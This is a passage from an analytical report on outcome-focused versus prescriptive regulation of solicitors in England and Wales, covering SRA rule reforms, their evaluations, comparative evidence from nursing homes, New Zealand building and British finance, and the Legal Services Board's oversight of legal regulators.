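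The Court of Appeal has since made seriousness part of the duties themselves. In a case against the law firm Dentons over money-laundering rules, it held that there is "an inherent requirement of seriousness" in deciding whether a solicitor has breached the principles or the mandatory parts of the code, as Legal Futures' *Breach of SRA rules must be “sufficiently serious” to be misconduct* reported. The tribunal must ask whether competent and reputable solicitors would consider the conduct serious enough to be professional misconduct, according to Solicitors Journal's *Dentons v SRA*. The court sent the case back to a new tribunal to decide that. The requirement gives solicitors some protection against punishment for trivial slips, but it also means they cannot tell from the text alone whether a slip is a breach.

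The SRA has also raised its threshold for investigating reports, according to Legal Futures' *SRA to explore “alternative regulatory tools” to investigations* (2026). It will no longer investigate some conduct that it once would have, although the wording of the duties has not changed.

### What solicitors told the evaluators

The Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, a research consultancy, carried out both evaluations of the 2019 rules. It surveyed solicitors in June and July 2021 and again in 2023, interviewed some of them, and analysed the SRA's complaints data. It also interviewed clients for both evaluations and surveyed 1,000 consumers for the second.

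| | One-year evaluation | Three-year evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Practising solicitors who responded | 2,347 (844 in full) | 1,718 (933 in full) |
| Practising solicitors interviewed | 26 | 71 |
| Familiar with the rules to a great or reasonable extent | 73% | 82% |
| Of those familiar, understood them very or reasonably well | 74% | 72% |

The executive summary of the first report gives slightly different figures, 74% for familiarity and 76% for understanding. The small fall in understanding between the two surveys was not statistically significant.

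The 72% figure for understanding the rules covers only respondents who were already familiar with them, although the SRA's summary could leave the impression that it covers everyone surveyed. Multiplying the percentage who were familiar with the rules by the percentage of those who thought they understood them suggests that the share of all respondents who met both conditions rose modestly, from about 54% to 59%.

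Opinions on the effects of the rules were mixed. In the first survey, 37% said the reforms had reduced the burden of compliance and 20% said they had increased it. The new principles and codes were easier to interpret and apply for 32% and harder for 29%. By the second survey, 71% said that under the rules they were trusted to a great or reasonable extent to use their professional judgement, while 51% found the rules very or fairly burdensome. Small firms valued being able to use their judgement about matters such as tiny sums left over in dead people's estates.

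Many of the solicitors who disliked the move away from prescription told the evaluators that they still consulted the old Handbook when they wanted clarity. They feared that the SRA would interpret the rules differently from a solicitor acting in good faith, and that unscrupulous colleagues would abuse the freedom. The evaluators noted that these critics tended not to give concrete examples of either. But a solicitor who follows withdrawn rules to be safe makes little use of the new freedom, which is the caution Black's paradox of compliance describes.

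The surveys have some limitations. The second reached about 1% of the solicitors the SRA regulates. That would be enough if they were typical, but people who choose to answer a survey about their regulator may not be. The interviewees were also volunteers. Neither survey tested anyone's knowledge, so a solicitor who confidently misunderstood the rules would have been counted as understanding them.

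Even perfect surveys of solicitors could not show whether clients were better off, because solicitors benefit from lighter rules whether or not their clients do. The consumers in the second survey were mostly satisfied, but many clients cannot judge the quality of legal advice. The reforms took effect for the whole profession on one day, a few months before the pandemic, so the evaluators had no comparable group of solicitors still working under the old rules.

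Complaints are better evidence in one respect, because they do not depend on solicitors' opinions. The second evaluation found no significant increase in complaints overall and no increase in those about client money. But its fieldwork ended in August 2023, and the law firm Axiom Ince closed that October. The firm's collapse changed the debate about client money. Misconduct reports also rose by 45% between November 2022 and October 2025, to 16,499. Nobody has shown that the 2019 rules caused either development, and the SRA says that complaints to many regulators have increased. Still, the evaluation's finding that the worst fears about the reforms had not come true now looks premature.

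### The return of detailed rules

The SRA has begun to add detailed requirements again, most controversially for compliance officers. On 31 July 2026 the LSB approved a new rule 8.4. Its main purpose is to keep the roles of COLP and COFA away from the people who control the firm, though some accounts describe it as splitting the two roles. By Mondaq's account, the rule applies to a firm with more than one manager or owner if its turnover exceeds £600,000 or its client money has exceeded £2 million during its latest accounting period. In such a firm, no manager or owner with authority over significant decisions could hold either role.

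A sole owner with a turnover above £600,000 could not hold either post. Some sole owners of smaller firms could be the COLP but not the COFA, although published accounts disagree about which ones. The SRA estimated that about 1,660 firms, or 18% of the market, would need to make changes, along with more than 400 firms run by a sole owner. Mondaq warns that the estimate rests on limited data.

The financial limits are bright lines and, like other bright lines, can produce arbitrary results. A firm with two partners, a turnover of £590,000 and £1.9 million of client money would fall outside the rule, while a firm with slightly more turnover and almost no client money would be covered. A sole practitioner complained in *Regulate sole practices on evidence, not turnover* (Legal Futures, 2026) that turnover "is not a measure of risk". The test of who has authority over significant decisions leaves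 much more to judgement, and firms would have to examine how their partners run the business as well as their job titles.

The Law Society made the stronger objection that the owner of a small firm would still control it whoever became COFA. An owner who can dismiss the COFA can probably also put pressure on them. A separate COFA might still notice missing money, but would need a lot of courage to report it.

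Small practices protested that the rule could put some of them out of business. The SRA announced a pause in September 2026 and confirmed in October that the rule would not take effect in January 2027 as planned, according to *SRA pushes "proactive supervision" as it mulls compliance role reform* (Rose, 2026). It is now consulting the profession and testing alternatives. In the meantime, it is pursuing the same aim through its supervisors' judgement, and will ask firms for assurances that their governance is suitable and their compliance staff are independent enough.

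Two other proposals from 2026 are closer to process rules. In April the SRA (2026) proposed that all solicitors record their learning needs, sign a declaration about them, and discuss ethical dilemmas with other solicitors every year. Its monitoring suggested that some solicitors were not behaving as it expected under the current approach. A later SRA review of 123 training records found that just under half did not explain how the solicitor had identified a learning need or why it mattered. Compulsory records would give inspectors more to check, but a signed declaration is weak evidence that a solicitor has learned anything.

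In July the SRA (2026) proposed that firms should give clients who complain a timeline for resolving the complaint, followed by regular updates. Each firm would choose its own timeline, so the rule would cover planning and communication but set no deadline. The SRA developed the proposal with the LSB, whose requirements on complaints the SRA must meet.

### Supervision before harm occurs

Outcome-focused rules let firms choose their methods, so a regulator that wants to prevent harm has to find out which firms are choosing badly. The SRA recognised this from the start, saying in 2010 that most firms would manage their own risks, which would free it to concentrate on the small minority that could not or would not comply. It also expected to assign dedicated supervisory staff to large or complex commercial firms.

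The SRA later rated firms' finances by three warning signs: owners taking out more than the firm's profits, the firm borrowing more than its net assets, and the firm borrowing too much overall. Firms with two or three signs were rated red, those with one amber and the rest green, according to Legal Futures' *SRA reveals financial instability indicators*. High-impact firms rated red were due to receive intensive supervision.

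By its own account, the SRA did not do enough of this kind of work. In its draft strategy for 2027–30, it describes its traditional approach as "too reactive and narrow" to identify emerging risks early (Rose, 2026, *SRA sets out plan for “comprehensive regulatory supervision function”*). By 2030 it wants to combine misconduct reports with other data to find the firms and markets where harm is likely. Supervisors would then work with higher-risk firms on their governance, controls or finances, and reduce their involvement as the risks fell. Enforcement would become one of several tools, and firms would deal with less serious matters themselves.

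Under the draft strategy, supervision would mainly mean having to supply data for most firms. This seems proportionate, because the SRA regulates around 9,000 firms and could not visit them all often. But the system also needs some independent checks on firms whose own figures make them look low risk.

The SRA's business plan for the year to October 2027 includes a new supervision function, which the SRA will fund partly through higher fees. The function builds on recent pilots and will concentrate on areas such as high-volume consumer claims and firms with complex structures. The SRA may talk to a firm about its problems or attach conditions to its authorisation before opening a formal investigation. But in November 2026 its chief executive, Sarah Rapson, said that the SRA could not yet supervise all higher-risk firms.

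## What studies of the two approaches found

Very few researchers have compared outcome-focused and prescriptive rules directly, and regulators that change their rules usually also change how they check compliance. The most useful evidence comes from law firms in New South Wales, nursing homes in Australia and the United States, housing in New Zealand, and British finance. Only the New South Wales evidence concerns lawyers, and it is about a process rule.

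### Law firms that assessed themselves

In 2001 New South Wales became the first jurisdiction to let law firms become ordinary companies with no limits on who could own the shares. To guard against commercial pressure on lawyers, the new law required each incorporated firm to have "appropriate management systems" for meeting its professional duties, but did not define them. *Adopting Law Firm Management Systems to Survive and Thrive* (Fortney and Gordon, 2012) describes how the state's Legal Services Commissioner, who handles complaints about lawyers, brought 35 people together for three days in 2003 to work out what the systems should involve. They included practitioners, educators, officials and the profession's insurer. The group decided against prescriptive rules. Over the following months, the Commissioner's office and others settled on ten areas that commonly led to complaints, such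 as delay, poor communication, conflicts of interest and the handling of client money.

The office then sent each incorporated firm a form. A director who was a lawyer had to rate the firm's systems against an objective in each area. The form gave examples of how to meet each objective, but firms did not have to follow them. If the director rated the firm compliant, the office replied that the firm need do nothing more. Otherwise, the office sent advice and asked the firm to report its progress. The office could also audit a firm, and a director who failed to maintain proper systems could lose the right to practise.

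Parker, Gordon and Mark (2010), in *Regulating Law Firm Ethics Management*, tested whether this worked using the office's complaints records and the forms from 620 firms. According to Fortney and Gordon's summary, complaint rates fell by two-thirds after firms first assessed themselves, and these firms had about a third of the complaint rate of unincorporated firms. Parker and colleagues describe their evaluation as preliminary, but the differences are very large for such an inexpensive measure.

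However, firms that rated themselves highly did not attract noticeably fewer complaints than firms that gave themselves low ratings. A smaller 2006 study of 200 firms had found that highly self-rated firms did attract fewer. The researchers concluded that firms benefited from what they learned and changed while filling in the form. That is plausible, but self-ratings may also be a poor measure of a firm's systems. A careful director may notice faults that a careless one misses, and so give a better firm a lower rating.

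The comparison with unincorporated firms is the weaker evidence because firms chose whether to incorporate. Only about 20% of law practices in New South Wales and Queensland had incorporated, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Those firms may already have been better managed, or may have had clients who complain less. Comparing the same firms before and after self-assessment avoids this problem, but other things could have changed at the same time, most obviously the firms' incorporation. The researchers tested for this and concluded that incorporation did not explain the fall in complaints.

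Two of the three authors worked for the Commissioner's office, so they were evaluating their own scheme. Clients also mostly complain about things they notice, such as slow replies and unexpected bills, so complaints are much less useful for judging whether lawyers misled a court.

Evidence from neighbouring Victoria suggests the opposite. In *Characteristics of Lawyers Who Are Subject to Complaints and Misconduct Findings*, Sklar, Taouk and colleagues analysed 15,887 complaints and the records of 20,090 lawyers between 2005 and 2015. Lawyers in incorporated practices had 37% higher odds of receiving a complaint in a given year than lawyers in traditional firms. The researchers adjusted for the lawyers' age, sex and authority over client money, and for the size and location of their practices. The odds were still higher for incorporated practices when the researchers counted only complaints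 that led to a misconduct finding, so weak complaints do not explain the result.

Victoria also required incorporated practices to have appropriate management systems. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Sklar and colleagues did not compare complaints before and after a self-assessment. They also did not adjust for the area of law, although family law accounted for 24% of the issues complainants raised. Still, the Victorian result makes it hard to believe that a legal duty to have good systems is enough alone.

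Susan Fortney, an American legal ethics scholar, later surveyed directors in New South Wales about what their firms had done with the form. She invited 356 directors, all from firms with at least two solicitors that had incorporated between 2007 and 2011, and 141 responded. When they first completed the form, 84% of the firms reviewed their policies or procedures, 71% revised some and 47% adopted new ones. Twelve percent of directors called the exercise meaningless box-ticking, while 66% disagreed. Directors rated its impact on ethical conduct lower than its impact on firm management, with averages of 1.85 and 2.47 on a scale from one (no impact) to three (high impact).

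These answers may be too favourable. The Commissioner had written to the firms about the survey, and directors who thought the form was a waste of time had less reason to answer a questionnaire about it. Fortney's co-author worked for the Commissioner and had helped to write the earlier study.

The survey also found that 92% of firms regularly checked lawyers' credentials, which was one of the form's examples of a control, but only 66% had a lawyer from outside the case review current files, which was not among the examples. Fortney and Gordon suggest that many firms used the form as a "cookbook", which fits Black's compliance paradox.

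### Thirty-one broad standards against more than 500 exact ones

In 1987 the Australian government introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes, including one that called for a "homelike environment" and another that required staff to respect residents' dignity. American homes had to meet more than 500 federal standards by 1986, and because many states added their own, most American inspectors were checking over a thousand. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) compared the two systems. The Braithwaites, both Australian academics, had expected inspectors to disagree constantly about standards as vague as Australia's, and were rather embarrassed when they described the Australian standards to American regulators.

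To test this, the research team placed an experienced nurse in about 50 homes during the normal government inspection. She and the inspectors each rated every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required", without discussing the standards. They then compared ratings and argued about the differences. Before that discussion, the correlation between their total scores for each home was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. They gave the same rating for a homelike environment in 88% of homes before discussion and 94% after.

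American studies that sent two teams to the same homes had much worse results.

| Study | Who inspected the same homes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, about 50 homes | A government team and a separate nurse, during the same visit | Correlation of 0.93 between total scores |
| Wisconsin, 20 homes | State inspectors, then federal inspectors about a month later | Both teams cited 8% of the 437 deficiencies |
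| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | A state team and an independent team, during the same visit | Both teams cited 58% of the deficiencies |
| Tennessee, 21 homes | Two state teams, a day apart | The second team repeated 25% of the first team's citations |

The last column mixes different measures, which exaggerates the contrast. The Australian figure covers every standard, including those that both sides thought the home had met, while the American figures cover only breaches. Suppose two American teams check the same 500 standards, and the first cites 20 breaches, the second cites 40, and only five appear on both lists. The second team has repeated 25% of the first team's citations, as in Tennessee. But the teams have agreed on 450 of the 500 standards, or 90%, which is slightly higher than the agreement in the Australians' first attempt at "homelike".

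But Braithwaite and Braithwaite report that American team leaders typically marked all the remaining standards as met without reading them, which would make much of that 90% worthless. Agreement in Australia was also about as common on bad ratings as on good ones, so it did not come from both sides passing everything. They concede that the samples were small, that every study had flaws, and that their conclusion may be wrong. They rely just as much on what they and their colleagues saw during 103 inspections in the two countries.

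Researchers saw that Australian nursing home inspectors could just about keep 31 standards in mind. After a visit, the team listed the good and bad evidence for each standard. They had to explain every rating to the home's managers, so if they had too little evidence on a standard, they had to get more. The American inspectors could not do this for a thousand standards. They formed a general view of what was wrong and then searched for a regulation to cite. The same fault might fit several regulations, so one inspector would cite one and another would cite three. An inspector from the Midwest said that her colleagues used about a tenth of the state's regulations repeatedly and never used most of the others.

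One American team found problems with the food in a home that were so bad it had no time to investigate them properly. It rated every dietary standard as met because it wanted to leave the matter to a dietician, who came two weeks later and failed the home on many of the same standards.

Legislators write more rules to control inspectors, but a longer list gives inspectors more to choose from, which the study calls a paradox of discretion. Exact tests also helped managers prepare for inspections. If inspectors counted the residents at an activity, a manager could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the count.

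Vague standards worked in Australia partly because inspectors agreed on how to decide what the standards meant. Inspectors may never agree on whether a meal is nice, for example, but they can ask the residents whether they like it. That made the outcome measurable, which is the condition Coglianese and his colleagues set for outcome-focused rules. Legal regulators would find this method harder to use, because few clients can judge legal work as easily as residents can judge a meal.

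Inspectors can agree on a rating and still be wrong. The paper compares such ratings to a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, which gives the same wrong measurement every time. To check whether residents controlled their own finances, Australian inspectors asked the home to explain its system, looked at the documents and asked residents and visitors about problems. Two inspectors who did this would usually agree, but both could miss a fraud that a full audit would have found. American inspectors watched staff hand out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more. The Australian visits reliably missed such errors. The paper accepts that its preferred system may be good only at finding problems that "shallow digging" can reveal. This seriously limits how far the lesson applies to client money, where the worst losses are deliberately hidden.

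Australia's later record supports this worry. In 2016 assessors passed the Oakden nursing home in South Australia on all 44 outcomes then in force, and a year later an inquiry exposed serious abuse and neglect there. Sheehy (2019) reported in *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis* that inspectors had found 45 of the 72 Australian homes run by Bupa, the country's largest provider, failing health and safety standards. A royal commission concluded in 2021 that substandard care was widespread.

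The 1995 comparison measured only whether inspectors agreed with each other, and these failures do not show that Australian inspectors had begun to disagree. The scandals also happened under a different process, because Australia had replaced the system of 31 standards in the late 1990s with one based on accreditation. But the new system's standards were still broad and stated outcomes. They did not protect residents when inspectors failed to look hard enough, as at Oakden. In Bupa's case inspectors did find the failures, but by then many homes had fallen below the standard.

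*Regulating Aged Care*, a 2007 book by Braithwaite and colleagues on the United States, England and Australia, uses the term "ritualism" for following procedures while losing sight of their purpose. Inspectors can do this when they check for 44 outcomes as well as when they check compliance with a thousand rules.

### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand's building code is the standard cautionary example of outcome-focused regulation, which the construction industry calls performance-based. The Building Act 1991 replaced a prescriptive system, and the new code took effect on 1 January 1993. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the change was meant to improve the economy by allowing more innovation and efficiency in building. The code required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could damage the building, but largely let builders choose how. A builder could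 follow an officially accepted method, which served as a safe harbour, or persuade whoever approved the plans that a different method would meet the requirement.

During the 1990s, builders put up many houses with smooth sealed cladding and little or no roof overhang. Water got in behind the cladding and could not easily get out. Many of these houses also had untreated timber frames, which rotted. The damage was often severe by the time an owner noticed it.

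Inspecting a new wall cannot show whether it will stay dry for years. The approver has to predict that from the design, the materials and the quality of the work, with little experience to draw on when the kind of cladding is new. According to Coglianese and his colleagues, outcome-focused rules are hardest to run in this situation.

Local councils did much of the checking, but the 1991 Act also allowed private certifiers to approve buildings. Builders could choose between them, so a strict certifier risked losing work. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* blames local implementation with weak "feedback loops", meaning that news of failures did not reliably reach the people who could act on it. Each council saw only the houses in its own district, and would have struggled to tell a few bad builders from a bad method of building. The same paper argues that the system's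 designers underestimated how uncertain its results were. Insurance and the threat of lawsuits were then poor at identifying and pricing the main causes of leaks. A building company could also close down before its houses began to rot, leaving the owners to sue the council.

Peter May, an American political scientist, published an early study of the affair in 2003. He argued that a system that gives builders more freedom must also make somebody accountable for the results, and that New Zealand had given builders that freedom without enough accountability.

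Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite an estimate by the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers that the repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* treats that as the lowest available figure, equal to about 6% of the country's annual output. The highest is NZ$33 billion, which assumes that 110,000 homes would cost an average of NZ$300,000 each to repair or replace. The estimates differ widely because nobody knew how many houses were affected. In 2011 the government offered to pay a quarter of an owner's agreed repair costs if the council paid another quarter.

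Zuccollo and Hensen report that earlier reviews blamed the performance-based law itself, but this seems too simple. Following an official standard counted as compliance, and that standard had come to permit untreated timber in wall frames. Some builders who used untreated timber were therefore following a detailed method that the authorities had accepted. A prescriptive code with the same mistake would also have produced rotten houses, perhaps more of them, since every builder would have had to follow it.

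New Zealand's Parliament kept outcome-based rules but tightened the checks. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis on the reforms, describes the 2004 system as "still performance-based but more conservative". The new law required councils to become accredited before they could approve building work, and it introduced licences for builders. The authorities also restored a detailed requirement for treated timber, which they now knew was needed.

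### The Financial Services Authority and the Consumer Duty

The FSA's long handbook included eleven short principles for firms. The financial crisis became visible in Britain in September 2007, when Northern Rock customers queued to withdraw their savings. The bank had financed its mortgages by borrowing heavily from other institutions, which had stopped lending.

In March 2008 the FSA's internal auditors reported that supervisors had not engaged enough with Northern Rock, that managers had not properly reviewed the supervisors' work and that too few people had been assigned to supervise the bank. The FSA had also scheduled the bank's full assessments three years apart, the longest interval it used. A year later the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, wrote in a wider review that supervisors had concentrated on whether banks had the right structures and processes, and had mostly left boards to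 judge whether their banks' strategies were sound. Hector Sants, the chief executive, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

The auditors' findings are more informative than Sants's remark. They found that the FSA was not looking closely enough, which would have been a problem with any rulebook. Northern Rock also did well under the capital rules, the most precise rules that banks faced. In June 2007 the FSA approved the bank's own method of calculating how much capital it needed, and the bank responded by announcing a higher dividend. Less than three months after the approval, it needed emergency support. Black's judgement that detailed rules did little better in the crisis seems fair.

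The misselling of payment protection insurance is a better test of how rules protect customers. For years, banks sold this insurance to borrowers, many of whom could not have claimed on it. The FSA had both principles and detailed sales rules at the time, but neither stopped the misselling. When the FSA later told firms to use the principles in deciding whom to compensate, the banks went to court, arguing that they could not owe compensation under a broad principle if they had obeyed the specific rules. They lost in 2011, and firms eventually paid more than £38 billion in compensation. The principles were useful for putting things right afterwards, much as they had been against Citigroup.

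The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over the FSA's work on the treatment of customers in 2013 and has since adopted a more demanding outcome-focused rule, the Consumer Duty. The duty has applied to products on sale since July 2023 and to older ones since July 2024. Its central principle requires a firm to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". The FCA explains this principle through three broader rules, which require firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. It also sets out what it expects on product design, price and value, customers' understanding, and support.

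The Duty combines outcome-focused and process rules. Firms must monitor the results their customers get, and a process rule requires the board to review those results at least once a year. The FCA also published more than 100 pages of guidance before the Duty took effect, evidently because it had learned that firms will ask what a principle means.

An early case involved guaranteed asset protection insurance, which covers the gap between what a car buyer paid or owes and what an ordinary insurer pays if the car is written off. The FCA found that insurers paid out only 6% of premiums in claims, and that some passed up to 70% to sellers as commission. In early 2024 firms with most of the market agreed to stop selling the product until they could show that it was fair value. No rule had set a minimum percentage for claims, but the outcome was fairly easy to measure, and the FCA had the figures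 and was willing to act on them.

The developments of 2025 mostly concern how much detail the FCA can remove from its rules. In February it dropped its expectation that every board appoint a director as "champion" of the Duty. In July it made it easier for lenders to discuss options with mortgage borrowers without giving formal advice, partly because the Duty already protected those borrowers. The same month, after complaints from the industry, the Chancellor asked the FCA to report on how the Duty applied to wholesale firms, which do not deal with the public directly but may help to make products that the public buys. So the FCA is relying on the broad duty to replace some detailed rules while firms are still asking how far it extends.

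These changes show that the Duty affects what the regulator and firms do, but they are weaker evidence that customers are better off. The Duty covered nearly the whole retail market at once and took effect while interest rates were rising quickly, so a change in prices or complaints since 2023 could have several causes.

### Separating the wording from the checking

In most of these cases the rules and the supervision changed, or differed, together.

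| Case | Difference in the rules | Other differences that could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales law firms | A new duty to have management systems | Advice from the regulator, the threat of an audit, a new company structure |
| Nursing homes | 31 broad standards instead of more than 500 exact ones | Discussion of every rating, training for managers, smaller homes |
| New Zealand houses | Outcomes instead of prescribed methods | Private certifiers, new claddings, untreated timber |
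| Consumer Duty | A duty to deliver good outcomes | Yearly board reviews, closer monitoring of results, rising interest rates |

The nursing home study comes closest to isolating the effect of the rules, but the number of standards may explain its results more than their wording does. Thirty-one prescriptive rules might also have produced consistent ratings, since inspectors could have remembered and discussed them all, but Braithwaite and Braithwaite did not observe such a system. They came to believe that whether regulation concentrates on outcomes depends more on how inspectors work than on how the standards are worded.

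The Northern Rock and New Zealand cases are useful because the kind of rule stayed much the same while the supervision changed. The FSA kept its principles after the crisis, hired more supervisors and told them to challenge banks' strategies. New Zealand kept its performance-based code and tightened the checks. In both countries, the people responsible for repairing the failed system evidently thought poor checking had been a large part of the problem. They had reasons to think so, but their decisions do not show that they were right, particularly since New Zealand also changed its rules on timber.

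The cases suggest that poor checking is more dangerous when people can choose their own methods. A building inspector with a list of approved materials can do a tolerable job without much expertise. If builders can propose any design that will keep water out, the inspector has to understand why a new kind of wall might fail. A regulator that changes to outcome-focused rules to save money on inspection is probably making a mistake, because it will need better inspectors even though the rules are shorter.

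A regulator could learn much more by introducing its changes in stages, instead of all at once as the SRA did. The Commissioner's office in New South Wales came closer to a real experiment. In 2004 it sent the self-assessment form to all 284 incorporated law firms then in existence, and 276 returned it. If it had sent the form to a random half of the firms first and to the rest a year later, a fall in complaints in the first group alone would have been strong evidence that the form worked. It could also have threatened only some firms with an audit, to test whether the threat was necessary.

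## How an oversight regulator checks a profession's own regulator

The LSB oversees the SRA in roughly the way the SRA oversees a law firm. It tells each frontline regulator what it expects, leaves most of the method to the regulator, and then has to check whether the method works, which has proved the hardest part. It does not handle complaints about solicitors or inspect their accounts.

### Rule changes and requests for information

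A frontline regulator needs the LSB's approval for most changes to its rules. Under the Legal Services Act, the LSB normally has 28 days to decide, which it can extend to 90. It can refuse only on grounds listed in the Act, such as harm to the regulatory objectives or to the public interest, so it cannot reject a rule just because it would have written a different one.

Some of these decisions matter a great deal to practitioners. In October 2018 the LSB let the Bar Standards Board (BSB) lower the standard of proof in misconduct cases, so that from April 2019 a tribunal had to find only that misconduct was more likely than not. An approval in October 2025 has allowed more than 1,000 chartered legal executives to conduct litigation independently, according to Solicitors Journal's *Regulators join forces to enhance guidance*. But approval does not show that a rule will work. The LSB also approved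 the restrictions on compliance officers that the SRA later paused.

The LSB can also require regulators to supply information. Its *Enforcement in legal services regulation* (2019) describes how it used such information to review how the SRA and the BSB handled misconduct. LSB staff read published material, met the enforcement teams, and studied internal guidance. They then analysed four years of case figures and met the tribunals that hear the most serious cases. The published method does not mention sampling individual case files, so the LSB could learn how fast cases moved and who had to approve each decision, but not much about whether the decisions were right. It concluded that both regulators met all six of its enforcement outcomes.

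An oversight regulator that reviews each regulator separately can miss inconsistencies between them. In 2022, several regulators had different interpretations of the law on who may conduct litigation, and they did not communicate well enough to settle the question. In September 2025, the High Court's judgment in the Mazur case disrupted many firms' arrangements for staff who lacked their own authorisation. Some firms reassigned work, and some staff lost their jobs or seniority. The Court of Appeal clarified in March 2026 that such staff could work under supervision.

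The LSB's review of the episode found that some regulators had judged non-compliance minimal without knowing enough about how supervision worked in firms. CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, accepted the findings but complained that the LSB had not recognised what it had itself missed. That complaint seems fair, since the LSB was the only regulator whose remit covered all the others. The LSB is now checking the five other kinds of work that the law reserves to authorised people, according to Legal Futures' *LSB launches review to avoid another Mazur crisis* (2026).

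### The performance assessment

The LSB's main routine check is the regulatory performance assessment, which it carried out every year until recently. The assessment used to have five standards and 27 outcomes. The Legal Services Board's *Regulatory performance assessment* (2023) describes the three standards that replaced them:

- **Well led:** the regulator has the leadership, resources and capability to work for the public.
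- **Effective approach to regulation:** it uses its knowledge to identify opportunities and deal with risks.
- **Operational delivery:** its everyday work, such as authorising, supervising and disciplining practitioners, is effective and focuses on the public interest.

Twenty "characteristics" of a good regulator support the standards, and a sourcebook gives examples of evidence for each one. This structure resembles the SRA's 2011 code, which paired outcomes with non-binding indicative behaviours. Helen Phillips, then the LSB's chair, said the new framework gave regulators more freedom in how they showed that they met the requirements (Legal Futures, *LSB promises regulators “greater autonomy” in performance regime*). The LSB thus made its own rulebook more outcome-focused, which created the same need for good inspection.

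The LSB gives regulators a traffic-light rating on each standard. Legal Futures' *BSB performance in the red as LSB raises SRA enforcement concerns* explains that green means "sufficient" assurance, amber "partial" and red "insufficient". A red rating means the LSB has serious concerns that need immediate action, which is not necessarily true of an amber rating.

The assurance rating describes how well a regulator has satisfied the Legal Services Board that it regulates well, which is not quite the same as regulating well. A competent regulator with poor records could be rated below a weak one with excellent records.

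The SRA's results changed sharply over a few years.

| Assessment | What the LSB assessed | Result for the SRA |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | Five standards, 27 outcomes | Met the outcomes still outstanding from the year before |
| 2022 | The same five standards, with new ratings | Green on four, with concerns about enforcement |
| October 2022 to May 2023 | Leadership and approach only | Passed both |
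| Published in 2025 | All three new standards | Red on operational delivery |

Legal Futures reported the earliest of these results under the headline *SRA and CLC given clean bill of regulatory health*. In 2022 the LSB called the SRA "a well-run regulator with a proactive and effective regulatory approach". A year later only the SRA and the tiny Costs Lawyer Standards Board passed the LSB's performance assessment, according to Legal Futures' *Biggest and smallest regulators top LSB performance assessment*.

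That year the Legal Services Board (LSB) did not assess operational delivery, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Legal regulators must do more on transparency and harm prevention, says LSB*. The LSB left it out because regulators had been having more trouble with leadership and approach, according to the board papers in its *Regulatory Performance Framework* (2023). This was a sensible use of limited staff if the earlier ratings were right. But it left supervision and enforcement, among other things, unassessed in a period that ended about five months before the law firm Axiom Ince closed.

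A full assessment might not have helped. In 2022 the LSB had looked at the SRA's supervision and given it a green rating.

By the 2025 report, the LSB rated the SRA's authorisation, supervision and enforcement "insufficient" and had serious concerns about how its executives and board worked together, according to the Law Gazette. The BSB also failed its assessment. The two bodies regulate more than 90% of legal professionals, according to the Legal Services Board's *Major legal regulators fall short in latest performance assessment*. If the LSB assesses them wrongly, it misjudges the regulation of nearly the whole market.

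Mark Evans, then president of the Law Society, blamed the "light touch" model that the LSB adopted in 2022, because it relied on regulators reporting on themselves. In New Law Journal's *Super-regulator's 'light touch' criticised* (2026), he said that the LSB had formed a positive view of the SRA from the SRA's own information while major failures were happening. Solicitors Journal's *Legal Services Board must enhance oversight* reports that he wanted the LSB to gather independent evidence. The Law Society is not neutral, because it represents solicitors, who pay for both regulators. The ratings support him on the main point, but the SRA was also rated well before 2022, when the LSB used the older, more detailed framework. So replacing broad standards with detailed ones probably would not be enough.

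The assessment has had some successes. In 2022 the Costs Lawyer Standards Board was the only regulator to score green on everything, after being the worst performer a few years earlier. Chris Nichols, a director at the Legal Services Board (LSB), said he had "no doubt" that the LSB's oversight was crucial to this. He has an interest in saying so, but a public red rating does give a small board a clear reason to act. The assessment had less effect on the Bar Standards Board, which scored two reds in 2022, improved the next year, and then scored two more, according to Legal Futures' *SRA and BSB in the dock over inadequate performance*.

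The board of the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) also follows the assessment closely. The SRA's *Legal Services Board (LSB) Performance assessment update* (2026) shows that in April 2026 the board was receiving progress reports on each of the LSB's current expectations, along with exceptions from the rest of the framework. This reporting helps turn criticism into action, but it may also lead a board to concentrate on what the overseer noticed last year.

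### Reviews, undertakings and formal powers

If routine monitoring leaves the Legal Services Board (LSB) unsure about part of a regulator's work, it can review that work more thoroughly, as it did in 2021 with the leadership of the Faculty Office, which regulates notaries. It can also pay an outsider to investigate. On 29 October 2024, the LSB published the law firm Carson McDowell's review of the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) and Axiom Ince, and announced enforcement action.

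Sometimes the LSB asks the regulator to commission the work instead. In May 2026 it asked the SRA to hire an external auditor to check whether the SRA had complied with the LSB's directions, with the report due by the end of June (Legal Services Board, 2026). An auditor the regulator chooses and pays is less independent than one the overseer appoints, but much better than self-reporting.

The LSB may also accept an undertaking, which is a formal promise to improve. It agreed voluntary undertakings with the BSB over the BSB's performance, according to Solicitor News' *LSB unveils tougher oversight as legal regulators face growing scrutiny*.

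The Legal Services Board can then use its formal powers if a regulator's conduct has harmed, or is likely to harm, one or more of the nine regulatory objectives. The Board's *LSB intensifies action to improve SRA performance and protect consumers* lists these powers.

| Section of the Act | Power | What it does | Use against the SRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | Performance targets | Requires and measures improvement in a specific area | March 2026, over SSB Law |
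| 32 | Directions | Requires the regulator to take specified action | May 2025, over Axiom Ince |
| 35 | Public censure | Puts a serious failure on public record | March 2026, over SSB Law |
| 37 | Financial penalty | Fines the regulator, including for some failures to comply with the LSB's requirements | None |
| 41 | Intervention | Lets the LSB, or somebody it nominates, take over regulatory functions | None |
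| 45 | Cancellation | Ends the body's status as an approved regulator | None |

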